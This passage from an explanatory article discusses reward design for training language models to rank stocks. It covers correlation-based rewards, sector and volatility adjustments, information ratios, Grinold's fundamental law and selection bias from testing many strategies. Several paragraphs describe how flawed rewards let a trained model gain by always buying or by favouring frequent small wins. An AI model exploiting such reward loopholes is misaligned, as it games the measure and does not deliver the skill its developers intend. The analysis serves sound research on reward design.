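The exact reward formula also matters because it again favours frequent small successes over avoiding rare large failures. The reward equals the correlation when the correlation is zero or negative. When the correlation is positive, the reward starts at about 0.5 and reaches only 0.73 for a perfect ranking. Suppose one method scores a correlation of +0.05 in 90% of weeks and −0.6 in the rest, while another alternates between +0.3 and −0.2. The first is slightly worse than random on average but earns a mean reward of 0.40, while the second earns only 0.19 despite its higher average correlation.

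Ranking stocks within a sector removes the sector's return as well as the market's. It works like Wang's comparison of each trade with random stocks from the same sector on the same day. The chipmaker portfolio would earn no reward unless its companies beat other chipmakers. Differences in beta are also usually smaller within a sector than across the market. However, the model gets no credit for choosing the right sector.

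A reward for ranking stocks well does not directly measure how a portfolio would perform. *AlphaPilot* (2026) trained a language model to write stock-picking formulas and based the reward on how well the formulas' scores correlated with short-term future returns. The paper lists as a limitation that the reward leaves out the full trading simulation. A formula can rank stocks well but lose money if it trades too often or concentrates on a few companies.

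Scaling returns by volatility instead adjusts for differences in risk between stocks. Suppose one stock has a beta of 1.5 and a volatility of 30%, and another has a beta of 0.5 and a volatility of 10%. A 10% market rise gives both a scaled return of 0.5, so the model no longer gains by choosing the riskier one. But both scores are positive, so it still gains by always buying. This bias remains in Trading-R1's labels.

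### How long does skill take to show?

Even a reward with every exposure removed would be mostly noise. The information ratio measures alpha relative to that noise by dividing alpha by the volatility of the returns that remain after the adjustment. The usual test for whether alpha differs from zero requires a t-statistic of about 2, and the expected t-statistic after *T* years is the information ratio times √*T*.

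| Information ratio | Years to reach a t-statistic of 2 |
|---|---|
| 0.25 | 64 |
| 0.5 | 16 |
| 1 | 4 |
| 2 | 1 |

An information ratio of 0.5 would be a good result for a professional fund manager, but confirming it takes 16 years. With the standard error of 7.2 points a year in Wang's tests, confirming a true alpha of 2 points would take about 52 years.

The same limit applies to training, and running it for longer on the same data doesn't add any information.

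More bets do. In 1989 the economist Richard Grinold published what he called the fundamental law of active management:

$$IR = IC \times \sqrt{BR}$$

*IC*, the information coefficient, is the correlation between forecasts and outcomes, and *BR*, or breadth, is the number of independent bets per year. With a correlation of 0.05, a manager needs 100 independent bets a year for an information ratio of 0.5. With 1,600 bets a year the ratio is 2, and one year is enough to reach a t-statistic of 2. Reaching it takes about 1,600 bets at either pace, because the t-statistic depends only on the correlation and the total number of independent bets.

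Two studies of the same six years show how the number of independent comparisons affects statistical significance. Deng and colleagues' rank correlation of 0.018, from 15 funds over 314 weeks, gives a t-statistic of only about 1.2 against random rankings. Reaching 2 would take around 17 years of data. *What Language Models Add to Healthcare-Equity Rankings* (2026) reports that a ranking based only on market data had almost the same correlation with one-month returns, 0.020, after adjusting for price and liquidity effects. Its t-statistic was 3.5 over 72 months, consistent with about 400 independent comparisons a month, whereas 15 funds provide about 14 a week.

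The result of Grinold's formula depends heavily on the bets being independent. If 100 bets have an average correlation of 0.05, they carry as much information as about 17 independent ones. The information ratio then falls from 0.5 to 0.2, and the time needed rises from 16 years to 95.

If removing the market, styles and industries lowers the average correlation between stock returns from 0.3 to 0.01, 500 stocks provide about as much information as 83 independent ones, instead of 3.3. Subtracting more than the index therefore lets a model learn much more about choosing between companies from the same year of data, which is a strong reason to do it even apart from the incentives.

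### Choosing the best of many attempts

These calculations assume that the developer tests one strategy instead of keeping the best of many. David Bailey and Marcos López de Prado worked out how high the winner should score by luck alone. If *N* independent strategies have no skill and their estimated Sharpe ratios have a standard deviation of *σ*, the best one should score about

$$\sigma\left[(1-\gamma)\,\Phi^{-1}\!\left(1-\frac{1}{N}\right) + \gamma\,\Phi^{-1}\!\left(1-\frac{1}{Ne}\right)\right]$$

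Here *γ* is about 0.577 (not risk aversion), *e* is about 2.718, and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. Their deflated Sharpe ratio, published in 2014, gives the probability that a strategy's true Sharpe ratio is above this level, allowing for the length of the record and unusually large gains and losses.

Neagu and colleagues tried 180 settings with each method and asset. For that many tries, the formula puts the expected best score 2.7 standard deviations above the average. Tesla's validation period had 324 days, so a Sharpe ratio estimated from it has a standard error of about 0.9. If the 180 agents were independent and no better than holding Tesla, which scored 1.24, we would expect the best to score about 3.6. DQL's winning score of 3.29 is below that, and it fell to 1.38 in the test. The agents weren't independent, because they shared data and a learning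 method, so luck should add less than this calculation assumes.

Searching also raises the standard of proof. To keep the chance of any false positive among 180 independent trials below 5%, a developer would need a t-statistic of about 3.6 instead of 2. A strategy with an information ratio of 0.5 would need 53 years of returns to reach that threshold, instead of 16 years to reach 2.

Choosing among rewards can also select for luck. A developer might train one model with the index subtracted, another with beta removed and several more with different factors, then keep whichever shows the most alpha. If ten such models had no skill and their results were independent, each with a standard error of 7.2 points, the best would show about 11 points of alpha on average by luck. Testing that model on a later period removes this bias, but only if the developer doesn't choose again after seeing the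 result.
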